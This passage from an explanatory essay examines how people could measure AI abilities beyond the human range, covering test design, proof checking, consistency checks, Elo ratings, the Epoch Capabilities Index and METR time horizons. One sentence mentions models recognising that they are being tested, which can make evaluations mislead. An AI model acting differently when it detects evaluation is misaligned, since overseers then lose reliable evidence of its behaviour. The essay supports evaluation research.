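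Genewein and colleagues suggest that one could restrict the score to tasks "of current and future human interest". This would make the score more relevant, but people would then have to agree on what interests them and how much. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) proposes measuring how quickly a system learns new skills instead of using humans as the standard. Its definition covers only "important" tasks, so someone must also judge which tasks are important.

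### Ranking minds without agreed weights

People can still rank some minds without deciding how much each ability should count. Suppose three systems take tests on three groups of tasks, with each group marked out of 100.

| System | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 20 | 66.7 | 62 |
| B | 60 | 60 | 70 | 63.3 | 64 |
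| C | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |

With equal weights, A is ahead of B. Raising the third group's weight slightly, to above 37.5%, puts B ahead. A researcher cannot tell from the test results whether 37.5% is too much or too little. C leads under any weights because it has the highest score in every group. A machine that was better than people at everything would be above them in the same sense, and Kelly would be wrong to call that meaningless.

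The size of C's lead, however, depends on the weights. C is 5 points ahead of A if the third group gets no weight and 75 points ahead if it gets all the weight. With equal weights, C leads B by 31.7 points and A by 28.3. With the other weights, it leads B by 31 points and A by 33. Until someone chooses the weights, it isn't clear whether A or B is further behind, and it makes no sense to state the gap as a single number.

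Even if the testers agreed on the weights, the size of the gap would still depend on whether they counted right answers or wrong ones. In the first group, C has about 6% more right answers than A but half as many wrong ones.

A machine doesn't need to be better at everything for its rank to be fairly secure. Imagine a system D that scores 95, 95 and 65. B beats it in the third group, but B has the higher weighted average only if that group gets more than 87.5% of the weight, over seven times as much as the other two together. This supports the usual definitions of ASI, which require superhuman ability in "virtually all" domains and so allow a few exceptions.

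"Everything" also has to refer to a particular list of tasks. Leike and Hutter proved that if the list contains all computable environments, no agent can be at least as good as another in every one of them and better in some. For any agent, someone could construct an environment that rewards its particular choices and punishes all others. For instance, a game could pay a fortune to anyone who makes a certain mistake that A makes and C avoids, and nothing to anyone else. C would then lose to A. Little is lost by leaving this game off the list, since nobody would want to play it, but even C's lead then depends on a decision about which tasks count.

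### Whether AI will keep some weaknesses

People may never build a machine like C, which Kelly thinks would violate the engineering rule that no design can be the best in every respect at once. He points out that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task. Such trade-offs are a good reason to expect an all-purpose AI to do worse than specialised AI systems built with the same resources. They don't show that it would do worse than people, who also face trade-offs and have much less computing hardware. An all-purpose AI could also use the specialised programs, as a person uses a calculator.

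Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI systems are very unlikely to reproduce every human ability, because training data are limited, training methods are imperfect and the systems' architecture is unlike a brain. They expect people to remain better at some things as long as the architectures differ, so they consider savant systems much more likely than a superintelligence that outperforms people at almost everything. Schneider is less sure. She can imagine AI remaining deficient in reasoning about consciousness, emotions or morality, but she can also imagine a future system that combines several kinds of AI and has no such gaps.

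So far, AI has been as uneven as they would expect. Genewein and colleagues report that AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in less than two weeks. It also found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers, and drafted repairs for them. But Genewein and colleagues also write that today's models have clear limitations in learning continually, working with very long contexts and planning robustly. A new employee who gradually learns how an office works is learning continually, and usually doing the other two as well.

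Particular weaknesses have often disappeared quickly, however. In February 2026, Chilson and Schwitzgebel gave interpreting everyday visual scenes as an example of what AI struggles to do. AI has become much better at more artificial visual problems, as the Gemini models' progress on the balance puzzles showed. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the best models' scores rose from almost zero to well over 50% within a few months. The models presumably didn't become much more like brains in that time, so their different architecture can't have been a lasting obstacle to these skills.

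The argument from architecture gives a good reason to expect AI to be much better at some tasks than at others, but not to expect its worst ability to fall below the human level. If people scored 50 on each of three tasks, a machine that scored 60, 500 and 9,000 would have very uneven abilities and still be better than people at all three. The limits of data and training are a stronger reason to doubt that AI will surpass people at everything, because some skills leave few records for a machine to learn from. How long those limits will last is an empirical question, and developers have a commercial interest in removing any that make their products less useful.

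The prediction that machines will always have some weakness is hard to refute, because there may always be another task that nobody has tried. How much it should reassure people depends on the task. People would keep an important advantage if machines never learned to plan months ahead, but it would matter very little if machines only remained poor judges of perfume.

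## Whether people can write and mark tests for minds beyond their own

If engineers ever build a machine that is better than people at everything, people will still need a way to find that out. According to one common argument, tests of their own making couldn't do it:

1. A test separates minds only if its questions are hard for them.
2. Questions that are hard for a mind far above the human level are beyond people.
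3. People can't write or mark questions that are beyond them.
4. So human-made tests can't measure a mind far above the human level.

The conclusion is only about measurement. A machine could be far more capable than people even if nobody could confirm it with an exam.

### Why strong minds need hard questions

Test designers can put the first premise in numbers with an item response model, which gives the chance of a correct answer from the test taker's ability and the question's difficulty:

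P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and *a* sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. Suppose a test has 100 questions, all with difficulty 3 and *a* equal to 1.

| Ability | Chance of getting one question right | Expected marks | Chance of full marks |
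|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 50 | Almost none |
| 4 | 73% | 73 | Almost none |
| 8 | 99.3% | 99.3 | 51% |
| 20 | 99.999996% | Almost 100 | 99.9996% |

Raising ability from 3 to 4 adds 23 marks, while raising it from 8 to 20 adds less than one. In about half of all sittings, minds of ability 8 and 20 would both get full marks, so the examiner couldn't tell them apart.

A longer test would help a little. Out of 10,000 such questions, a mind of ability 8 would get about 67 wrong and a mind of ability 20 would probably get none wrong. But a mind of ability 20 makes about one mistake in 24 million questions, so telling it from a mind of ability 30 would take tens of millions of questions and an answer key with practically no errors. Harder questions work much better. On 100 questions of difficulty 14, a mind of ability 8 would probably get them all wrong and a mind of ability 20 all right.

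Esposito and Zhang (2026) assume in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that a question separates AI systems best when its difficulty is close to their ability. They expect the cost of replacing outdated questions to rise faster and faster, since few experts can write questions that are hard for the best models.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest achievable score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes several tests at or near this point. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, and had near-perfect results on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI described these scores as the limit of what the tests can measure.

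Two pupils can both get full marks even if one of them crossed out half the page, so their working can show differences that their marks don't. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses records of how models solve easy tasks to predict how well they will do on harder ones. Hiding the models' reasoning made the predictions three to four times less accurate in coding, cybersecurity and science. Easy questions can therefore help separate minds too. But the method relies on earlier models whose results on harder tasks are already known, so somebody still has to write those tasks.

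### Why people might be out of their depth

The second premise is often false for today's uneven AI systems, which can fail at things people find easy. The premise is much more plausible for a machine that is better than people at everything.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that a superintelligent machine would make decisions nobody could understand. He gives the example of a program that weighs a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. People can follow an explanation that cites only the two most important facts, but it is inaccurate because the other 98 also counted. Listing all hundred with their weights would be accurate but not much use to anyone. For a superintelligence, Yampolskiy thinks, some fully accurate explanations would be too complex for any human. He compares the cleverest person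 to a small child whose parents are trying to explain where babies come from.

Yampolskiy predicts a barrier at concepts that require an IQ above 250, because no person has ever tested so high. The figure adds nothing to his argument. On a bell curve, only about one person in 10²³ would have an IQ of 250, so there can be no evidence about which concepts such a person could grasp but someone with an IQ of 240 could not. The comparison with the child doesn't depend on the number. Yampolskiy concedes that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than inventing it, but adds that both may still take more than the cleverest human has.

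Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, makes the argument more general, starting from the principle that "judgement is bounded by perception". For example, an examiner who can't tell red from green and is marking a colour-sorting test will give the same mark to a pupil who mixes up the red and green cards as to one who sorts them perfectly. Mahran proves that this limit works in one direction only. If the pupil misses a distinction that the examiner can see, enough questions will expose the failure, so passing establishes a minimum for what the pupil can perceive. It doesn't establish a maximum, because a pupil who sees every distinction that the examiner sees, and many more, can pass every test the examiner is able to mark.

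According to Mahran, a sharper examiner can raise that minimum, but testing the pupil harder can't. A group of examiners may be sharper than any of its members if each notices something the others miss. With a colour meter, even an examiner who can't see red can mark the colour-sorting test, and Mahran's theory allows an examiner's tools to count as part of the examiner. The test is therefore limited by what people can find out with their instruments, which is much more than they can see or understand unaided.

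### Checking without solving

Examiners often don't need to be able to answer a question themselves to write it or mark the answers. For example, someone with only a pencil may have to try two dozen primes to find that 8,633 is 89 × 97, but anyone can check that answer with one multiplication.

Finding a number's factors quickly becomes much harder than checking them as the number gets longer. A laptop can choose two 300-digit primes and multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no ordinary computer using the standard methods could recover them from the product within a human lifetime. So an examiner with no talent for factoring can set a question that defeats every expert, and can make the next one harder by adding digits. However, the test covers only one narrow skill, and a machine that discovered a fast general method would go from failing to factor the long numbers to factoring all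 of them.

#### Planted answers

An examiner can mark factoring questions without being good at factoring, because the examiner chooses the answer first and builds the question from it. José Hernández-Orallo, who with David Dowe called in 2012 for questions whose difficulty is defined mathematically, applies the same method to sequences in *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026). An AI model generates a rule, such as the first letters of the chemical elements in order. The test taker sees the start of the resulting sequence (H, H, L, B, B, C, N, O and so on) and has to supply the next five terms.

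A sequence question is fair only if no other rule that is about as simple gives a different next term. For example, the sequence a, b, b, c, c is unfair. The next letter is c if the first letter appears once, the second twice and the third three times, but it is d if every letter after the first appears twice. An examiner can usually remove the ambiguity by showing more terms.

Hernández-Orallo estimates each question's difficulty with a fairly weak language model. The question counts as certified if that model can continue the sequence correctly with the help of a hint. The difficulty, in bits, is:

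difficulty = cost of the cheapest successful hint + log₂(number of tokens the model processes)

A hint takes more bits the less predictable it is from the sequence. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. If the hint takes 20 bits and the model needs 1,024 (2¹⁰) tokens, the difficulty is 20 + 10 = 30 bits. A systematic search for the answer might have to try about 2²⁰ hints with 1,024 steps each, or 2³⁰ steps in total.

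Of the 151 sequences, 51 passed all the checks with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, as the reference. Twelve models took the test and did worse on questions with more bits (rank correlation −0.79). The strongest was a version of GPT-5.6, the model that had scored 136 on Tracking AI's offline IQ test. Its estimated success rate fell below a third at 190 bits, and the hardest certified question had 380. A weak model was thus enough to certify questions well beyond the ability of a much stronger one.

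There were few hard questions, and they were all sequences. The number of bits is an upper estimate, because there may be a shorter hint that nobody found. Still, the experiment contradicts the idea that an examiner must be at least as clever as the examinee.

#### A proof nobody could read

Mathematicians can go further and ask questions that nobody knows how to answer. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with the company's AI model Claude, released a proof of it. The proof is 17 million lines long, so someone reading one line a minute for eight hours a day would need 97 years to finish it.

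It took about a day to check. Alpöge wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. The checking program doesn't need any insight into prime numbers. It only confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, as a clerk can check a long column of sums without knowing what the money was for. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four grounds:

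- Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several separately written programs checked the proof and accepted it.

Two of those programs come with proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one of them took three and a quarter minutes on a machine running 64 threads.

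People still had to check the formal statement themselves, because if it had contained a mistake, the programs could have accepted a valid proof of something else. This required understanding the statement, which is a much smaller task than understanding the proof. The statement takes up only two lines of code, while the proof fills 175,187 files. The statement also existed before the proof, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports that the project had produced it.

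One of Yampolskiy's examples of incomprehensibility is an explanation too long for anyone to survey. The Riemann proof may well be incomprehensible in this sense, and the Lean and Mathlib communities are still looking forward to work that will explain its ideas, but people know that it is correct. Being unable to understand an answer is a different problem from being unable to mark it, and Yampolskiy's argument is mainly about understanding.

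An open problem is also a poor measure of ability because nobody knows beforehand how hard it will be for a machine. Mathematicians' 167 years of failure showed only that the Riemann hypothesis was very hard for people. Hernández-Orallo points out that theorem proving can be marked reliably but has no scale of difficulty until somebody finds a solution. The proof shows that its makers got further than everyone who had tried before them, but not how much further.

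### Foreseeing the win but not the moves

Most tasks have no proof checker, but people can judge some of them by waiting for the result. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, rejected it, saying "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that authors can't work out what a mind greater than their own would do.

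*Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that people can predict the results of a smarter mind's actions even when they can't predict the actions themselves. Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers couldn't play that well, so they couldn't predict all its moves. But they could predict that it would try to win, and the stronger it became, the more confident they could be that it would succeed.

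Arbital makes the point more precise with an imaginary second program. On each turn, a spectator writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and the second program picks a move at random with exactly those probabilities. The spectator then has the same expectations about the next move for both programs, but expects Deep Blue to win the game and the random program to lose. A surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a strong one that the spectator overlooked, while a surprising move from the random program is probably a blunder.

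Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* compares Garry Kasparov with "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not a contender for the world championship. A weak player who tries to guess their moves will make the same guesses for both, and might wonder what it means to believe that Kasparov is better. But when the two play each other, Kasparov should win most of the decisive games, and a spectator who knows only the rules can see who won.

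Contests allow people to compare minds that are both far better than they are, which is how chess programs get their ratings. The opponent makes the test hard, so nobody needs to write difficult questions, and the examiner only has to recognise checkmate. The same approach works wherever people can state the goal and check reasonably soon whether a machine has reached it. For example, engineers can compare bridges designed by two machines by loading both until they break.

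Sometimes people can recognise skill without knowing the goal. In an Arbital thought experiment, people find a huge alien machine with superconducting cables and well-made pipes. Engineers might see how efficiently it moves energy and conclude that its designers were more intelligent than humans, even if they did not know what the machine was for.

### Catching mistakes without an answer key

Even when the right answer won't be known for years, an examiner can check whether a system's answers contradict each other. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested AI systems on tasks where the researchers didn't know the right answers but knew how the answers should fit together. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of two positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would sometimes get worse over the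 years, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record.

In each case at least one answer had to be wrong, though the researchers often couldn't tell which. The chess example is the most relevant because the engine could beat any of the people who detected its mistakes. An examiner can detect a mistake by a superhuman player without being able to play well.

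*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures how serious a contradiction between forecasts is by the profit someone could make from it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 60% chance that it won't, and will pay 60 cents for a bet on each outcome that pays $1 if it comes true. A trader who sells the forecaster both bets collects $1.20, pays out $1 on the one that comes true, and keeps 20 cents whether or not the bill passes. The actual measure uses a more complicated market, in which prices move as people trade, and counts a forecast as inconsistent if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01 in a market with a $1 subsidy.

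Answers can pass such consistency checks and still be wrong. A forecaster who gives every bill a 10% chance of passing and a 90% chance of failing will never lose money to the trader, even in a parliament that passes nearly everything. Consistency checks can also hit a ceiling, since two machines that never contradict themselves get the same perfect result even if one is right much more often than the other.

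Any test can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. This is one reason OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) recommends reading its alignment results alongside findings on evaluation awareness.

### When people are the answer key

Many important tasks have no proof to check, no clear win or loss, and no early result. The UK's AI Security Institute warns that people will be unable to evaluate highly capable AI systems on high-stakes tasks, and is particularly concerned about AI research tasks.

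Even in mathematics, marking can go wrong when there is no formal proof. In *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) had two automated judges mark five models' answers to thousands of competition problems. The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers, and two mathematicians examined a sample of 100. After excluding faulty problems and faulty official answers, the older judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining cases, mostly because it misjudged whether two formulas were equivalent. The choice of judge mattered most on the hardest problems, where it changed one model's score by 12 percentage points, compared with 3.3 on the easiest.

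In eleven of the 100 disagreements, the official answer was wrong or incomplete. One problem asked for all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The official answer listed four pairs. GPT-5 gave a more general answer, which also covers 9 and 2 (17 divides 85). The newer judge had been instructed to trust the official answer, so it marked GPT-5's answer wrong. A test taker can therefore lose marks for an answer that is better than the official one. In mathematics, at least, people can check which answer is right, in this case by doing the division.

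#### Judging research ideas

People have no sure way to settle which of two research proposals is better before anyone has carried them out. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), published in August 2026, tests this kind of judgement. An AI model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test has 92 pairs, and a model taking the test has to identify which proposal in each pair the researchers preferred.

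The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, while others had more ordinary causes, such as someone misreading a proposal.

A little arithmetic shows what this does to the test. Suppose each expert picks the better proposal with probability *c*, and their mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

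agreement = c² + (1 − c)²

An agreement of 77% makes *c* about 87%. A judge who was always right would then match the experts' choices only 87% of the time, and a machine could score 100% only by reproducing the experts' mistakes. The perfect judge would score 10 points more than an ordinary expert. A model's score on TASTE is also uncertain by roughly 10 points in either direction, so the test could barely distinguish a perfect judge from a good researcher.

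Real experts probably share some of their mistakes, so they can agree on a wrong answer. In the 1920s most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move. If they had marked a test on it, they would have agreed closely with one another and marked Wegener's correct answers wrong.

Baig and colleagues reached 77% agreement partly by choosing which judgements to keep. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement was 68% among judgements they held with strong confidence after discussion, and rose to 77% when the test kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. This is a sensible way to make a reliable test, but it removes the close calls, where exceptionally good judgement would matter most.

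The experts might agree more often under better conditions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the experts had only about ten minutes per proposal and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Agreement is 83% under a stricter way of counting, though this covers only 50 of the pairs. Even at 83%, a perfect judge would score about 91% by the same arithmetic.

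### Where the argument fails

The third premise combines two claims, that people can't write questions they can't answer themselves and that they can't mark the answers. The first is almost always false, since anybody can ask for a proof of an open conjecture, a cure for Alzheimer's disease or a plan to prevent wars. The only difficulty is that people often can't tell in advance how hard such a question is, so they can't choose one that suits the ability they want to measure.

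The claim about marking is true for some tasks and false for others.

| Task | How people can mark an answer they couldn't have produced | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring, sequences with planted answers | Compare it with the known answer | Narrow range of skills |
| Mathematical proofs | Run a proof checker | People must get the statement right |
| Chess and other contests | Apply the rules and see who wins | Needs a strong opponent |
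| Forecasts | Look for contradictions, then wait | Contradictions reveal only some mistakes |
| New drugs and machines | Try them out | Slow and expensive |
| Research priorities, long-term strategy | Ask other people | A better answer may look like a mistake |

The argument fails for the tasks in the first three rows, because people can already set questions they can't solve themselves and mark the answers with confidence. It also fails for forecasts, drugs and machines, but there examiners have to wait for the results before they can mark the answers. One success could be luck, so they need a long record.

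The argument is strongest for the last row. People can sometimes move a task out of that row by splitting off a part they can check. For example, a research plan may predict the outcome of an experiment that a laboratory can run next month. But nobody can mark a plan to keep the peace for a century until the century is over, and even then historians will disagree about how much the plan contributed to the peace.

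## Scales that continue past the human range

IQ tests turn marks into a measurement by comparing the test taker with a norm group, which doesn't work once a machine outscores everyone in the group. Chess ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score for AI models, don't need a norm group. Two other scales still use people as a reference. One is based on how long people take to complete a task, and the other on what large groups of people have achieved.

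### Chess ratings

Chess players use a rating system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. A rating predicts results. The share of the points that a player should win, counting a draw as half a point, is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) ÷ 400))

Players with equal ratings are expected to score half the points each, and a player who is 200 points ahead is expected to score 76%. After each game, a player's rating rises if they scored more than expected and falls if they scored less. For top players, the change is ten times the difference between the actual and expected scores, so a player who was expected to score 0.76 and drew loses 2.6 rating points.

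The curve has the same shape as the one in the item response model, but it uses an opponent's strength instead of a question's difficulty. *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, covers the two approaches together.

The highest chess rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. The best engines are rated a little over 3,600 on computer rating lists, about 750 points higher. With that gap, the Elo formula gives Carlsen at his peak an expected score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^1.875), or about 1.3% of the points, which is equivalent to about one draw and 37 losses in 38 games.

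Such a gap can be measured through intermediate opponents, without hundreds of hopeless games between the two players. Suppose engine A takes 90% of the points against the world champion, and engine B takes 90% against engine A. Each score implies a gap of about 382 rating points, so B is about 763 points above the champion even if the two have never played each other. More engines can extend the chain as far as the game allows, and only the first step needs a human player.

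#### Where chess ratings stop

The rating formula has no maximum, but the game limits ratings because a perfect player can't improve. Draws also hide differences in skill long before anyone plays perfectly. A perfect player who beat today's best engine in 2 games out of 100 and drew the other 98 would take 51% of the points, which is a lead of only 7 rating points. Organisers of engine tournaments partly get around this by starting games from lopsided positions and letting each engine play both sides.

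Chess skill has a limit, so an ASI's chess rating might be barely higher than that of Stockfish, a free program that runs on a phone. Contests with no known limit, such as attacking and defending computer networks, would leave more room for higher ratings. But each contest needs its own rating, and Stockfish's rating measures only its ability to play chess.

Ratings are also meaningful only in comparison with others from the same pool of players, since adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change any predicted result. Engine ratings come almost entirely from games against other engines, and the last big match between a world champion and a leading engine was in 2006, when Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik. The figure of 750 points compares two pools whose players have rarely met since then, so it could easily be off by a hundred points or more.

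AI leaderboards have their own rating pools. Claude Fable 5.2 led one for building interactive 3D scenes with 1,271 points in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026). A casual club player might have the same rating in chess, but the two ratings can't be compared. Fable's 67-point lead over the next model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, is meaningful because it implies that Fable should win about 60% of direct comparisons. Unlike chess, scene-building has no rules that determine the winner, so somebody has to judge which scene is better, and the ratings can't reflect differences in quality that the judge can't see.

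### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, covers many skills at once. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from dozens of benchmarks, and it can compare models that have never taken the same test. Some 2025 data that Epoch AI published on three mathematics benchmarks show how:

| Model | School word problems (GSM8K) | Competition problems (OTIS Mock AIME) | Very hard problems (FrontierMath, tiers 1–3) |
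|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54% | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Not tested | 87% | 25% |

Mistral 7B and GPT-5 have no test in common, but they can be compared through GPT-4o mini, which shares one with each. GPT-4o mini did much better than Mistral 7B on the school problems and much worse than GPT-5 on the competition problems. GPT-5's result on FrontierMath then shows how much harder that test is than the others, and FrontierMath can help place models for which the competition problems are too easy.

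Epoch AI does this for all models and benchmarks together. It uses the item response model with a whole benchmark in place of a single question, and estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty from the scores alone. It also estimates a slope, which determines how sharply scores on a benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4 on the index, and different slopes:

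| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score for a model at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score for a model at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had earlier put Astra at 166. Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model behind the scores as results come in, which can change old scores and may explain the difference. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra later matched Fable 5.2, as the blogger Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026).

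The leading score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning had gained about 6 points a year. Using data from early September 2026, Epoch AI projected that the newer trend would reach about 168 by mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the top of that range. One model is weak evidence that progress has sped up again. However, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposes detecting such accelerations as one use of this method, for instance if AI starts to do AI research.

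#### Why 174 is not an IQ

Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test because both are meant to capture a broad ability rather than one skill, but the scores resemble IQs only by accident. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. A score of 100 is about the level of LLaMA-13B, a weak model from early 2023, rather than the human average, so a score of 174 does not indicate extraordinary genius, as an IQ of 174 would.

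If Epoch AI had given its two reference models 1,300 and 1,500 points, every comparison between models would stay the same, but Fable 5.2 would score 1,740. Journalists could then have reported that an AI had passed the 1,600 that Mo Gawdat predicted.

The index also ranks models slightly differently from an IQ test. GPT-5.6 scored 136 to Claude Fable 5's 130 on Tracking AI's offline IQ test, while Fable 5 scores 162 on the index and the best GPT-5.6 model scores 161, a difference well within the margin of error.

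In theory, a gain from 100 to 110 on the index is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but the practical value of a gain depends on the task. By the formula, a 14-point gain would take a model at 140 from 25% to about 86% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to about 67% on WeirdML. Because the scale has no true zero, Fable 5.2's 16% higher score doesn't mean it is 16% more capable than GPT-5.

A single score also hides differences between skills. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. The index would fit human test takers even less well. Most people find visual puzzles easy and graduate science questions almost impossible, while many models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single position on the index would predict a person's results on both.

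#### Where the index stops

Like an Elo rating, the index has no maximum in theory, but in practice it needs tests that the best models still partly fail. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its test scores fall between 10% and 90%. At Fable 5.2's index score of 174, the formula predicts about 99.8% on ARC-AGI and 91% on WeirdML, so neither test would count towards the four scores Fable 5.2 needs.

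A machine that got full marks on every benchmark would have no definite place on the scale until people added harder tests, which they can mark in some subjects but not in others. The index could therefore keep rising in mathematics and programming while becoming less informative about judgement or strategy.

Even below that limit, companies can train models with popular benchmarks in mind, and the index would then overestimate what those models can do elsewhere. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

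### Whether capability follows the logarithm of compute

Some commentators argue that a scale like the ECI rises with the logarithm of computing power, so that each tenfold increase adds the same number of points. If so, exponential growth in computing power would produce only steady growth in intelligence, and an IQ in the thousands would be very hard to reach.

Genewein and colleagues estimate the yearly growth in "effective compute" by multiplying three growth factors: 1.5 for the amount of hardware a dollar buys, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for more efficient algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. If effective compute grows tenfold a year and the best ECI score rises by 14 points a year, each tenfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a 14-point rise.

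But any two steady trends can be matched this way. A better test is whether the number of points per tenfold increase in effective compute stays the same when one of the trends changes, and it doesn't seem to. The index rose by 6 points a year for the older kind of model and 14 for the newer kind. A different analysis by Epoch AI, using data from 2021 onwards, found about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards. Unless effective compute also began to grow about twice as fast in 2024, a tenfold increase corresponded to more points after that year than before it.

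A defender could reply that effective compute did grow faster, because learning to reason at length was itself a big improvement in algorithms. This reply preserves the claim that scores follow effective compute, but makes it nearly circular. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much less computing a model needs to reach a given score. If they count every unexpected rise in scores as extra effective compute, scores will always follow effective compute.

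A model's chance of passing a test rises along a symmetrical S when plotted against the logarithm of compute, as a person's chance of answering an IQ question correctly does when plotted against ability. Supporters also cite this similarity, but almost any pace of progress would produce something like an S, because test designers pick questions that current models mostly fail and stop using them once models mostly pass. The ECI's formula imposes the S shape. It makes no assumption about compute, though, so a stable relationship between ECI scores and compute would be a real discovery.

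Genewein and colleagues think that continued exponential growth in effective compute could lead to linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth or something in between. Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the unit used to measure it. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of the tasks that models could complete. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year corresponds to a sevenfold increase in task length every year.

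If the logarithmic claim is right, it is evidence against the giant IQs. The best score on the offline IQ test rose by about 16 points a year from April 2025 to July 2026. If each tenfold increase in effective compute added 16 points, and the scale remained meaningful far above 145, a model at 136 would need more than 90 further tenfold increases to reach 1,600. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so hardware could not supply most of that increase, and algorithms would have to become enormously more efficient.

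### METR's time horizon

The task lengths in that comparison come from METR, which defines an AI system's time horizon as the length of task, measured in human working time, that the system completes half the time. METR pays skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI system and fits a curve to the results. If the system completes nearly all the tasks that take people an hour, half of those that take a day and few of those that take a week, its time horizon is a day.

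The model may need only minutes for a task that would take a person a day. But it fails half the time on tasks of that length, so an employer couldn't safely hand over a day's work. For a job that needs 99% reliability, the usable length would be much shorter.

Time has a true zero, so one horizon can be ten times as long as another. The model with the longer horizon isn't necessarily ten times as capable, because a week-long project may need skills that an hour-long one never uses. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the horizon, as Epoch AI does, because progress then looks like a straight line.

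METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about two and a quarter hours in August 2025. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR warned that the estimate was extremely noisy because the model could complete nearly all of METR's test tasks.

The ECI gives a rough estimate of Fable 5.2's horizon. Fable 5.2 scores 24 points above GPT-5. At 5 points per doubling, that is almost five doublings, or a horizon of about 64 hours. The same calculation starting from Opus 4.6 gives about 200 hours. So the horizon might be anywhere from eight working days to five working weeks, if the 2025 rate of points per doubling still holds.

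#### Tasks that are too long, and tasks with no length

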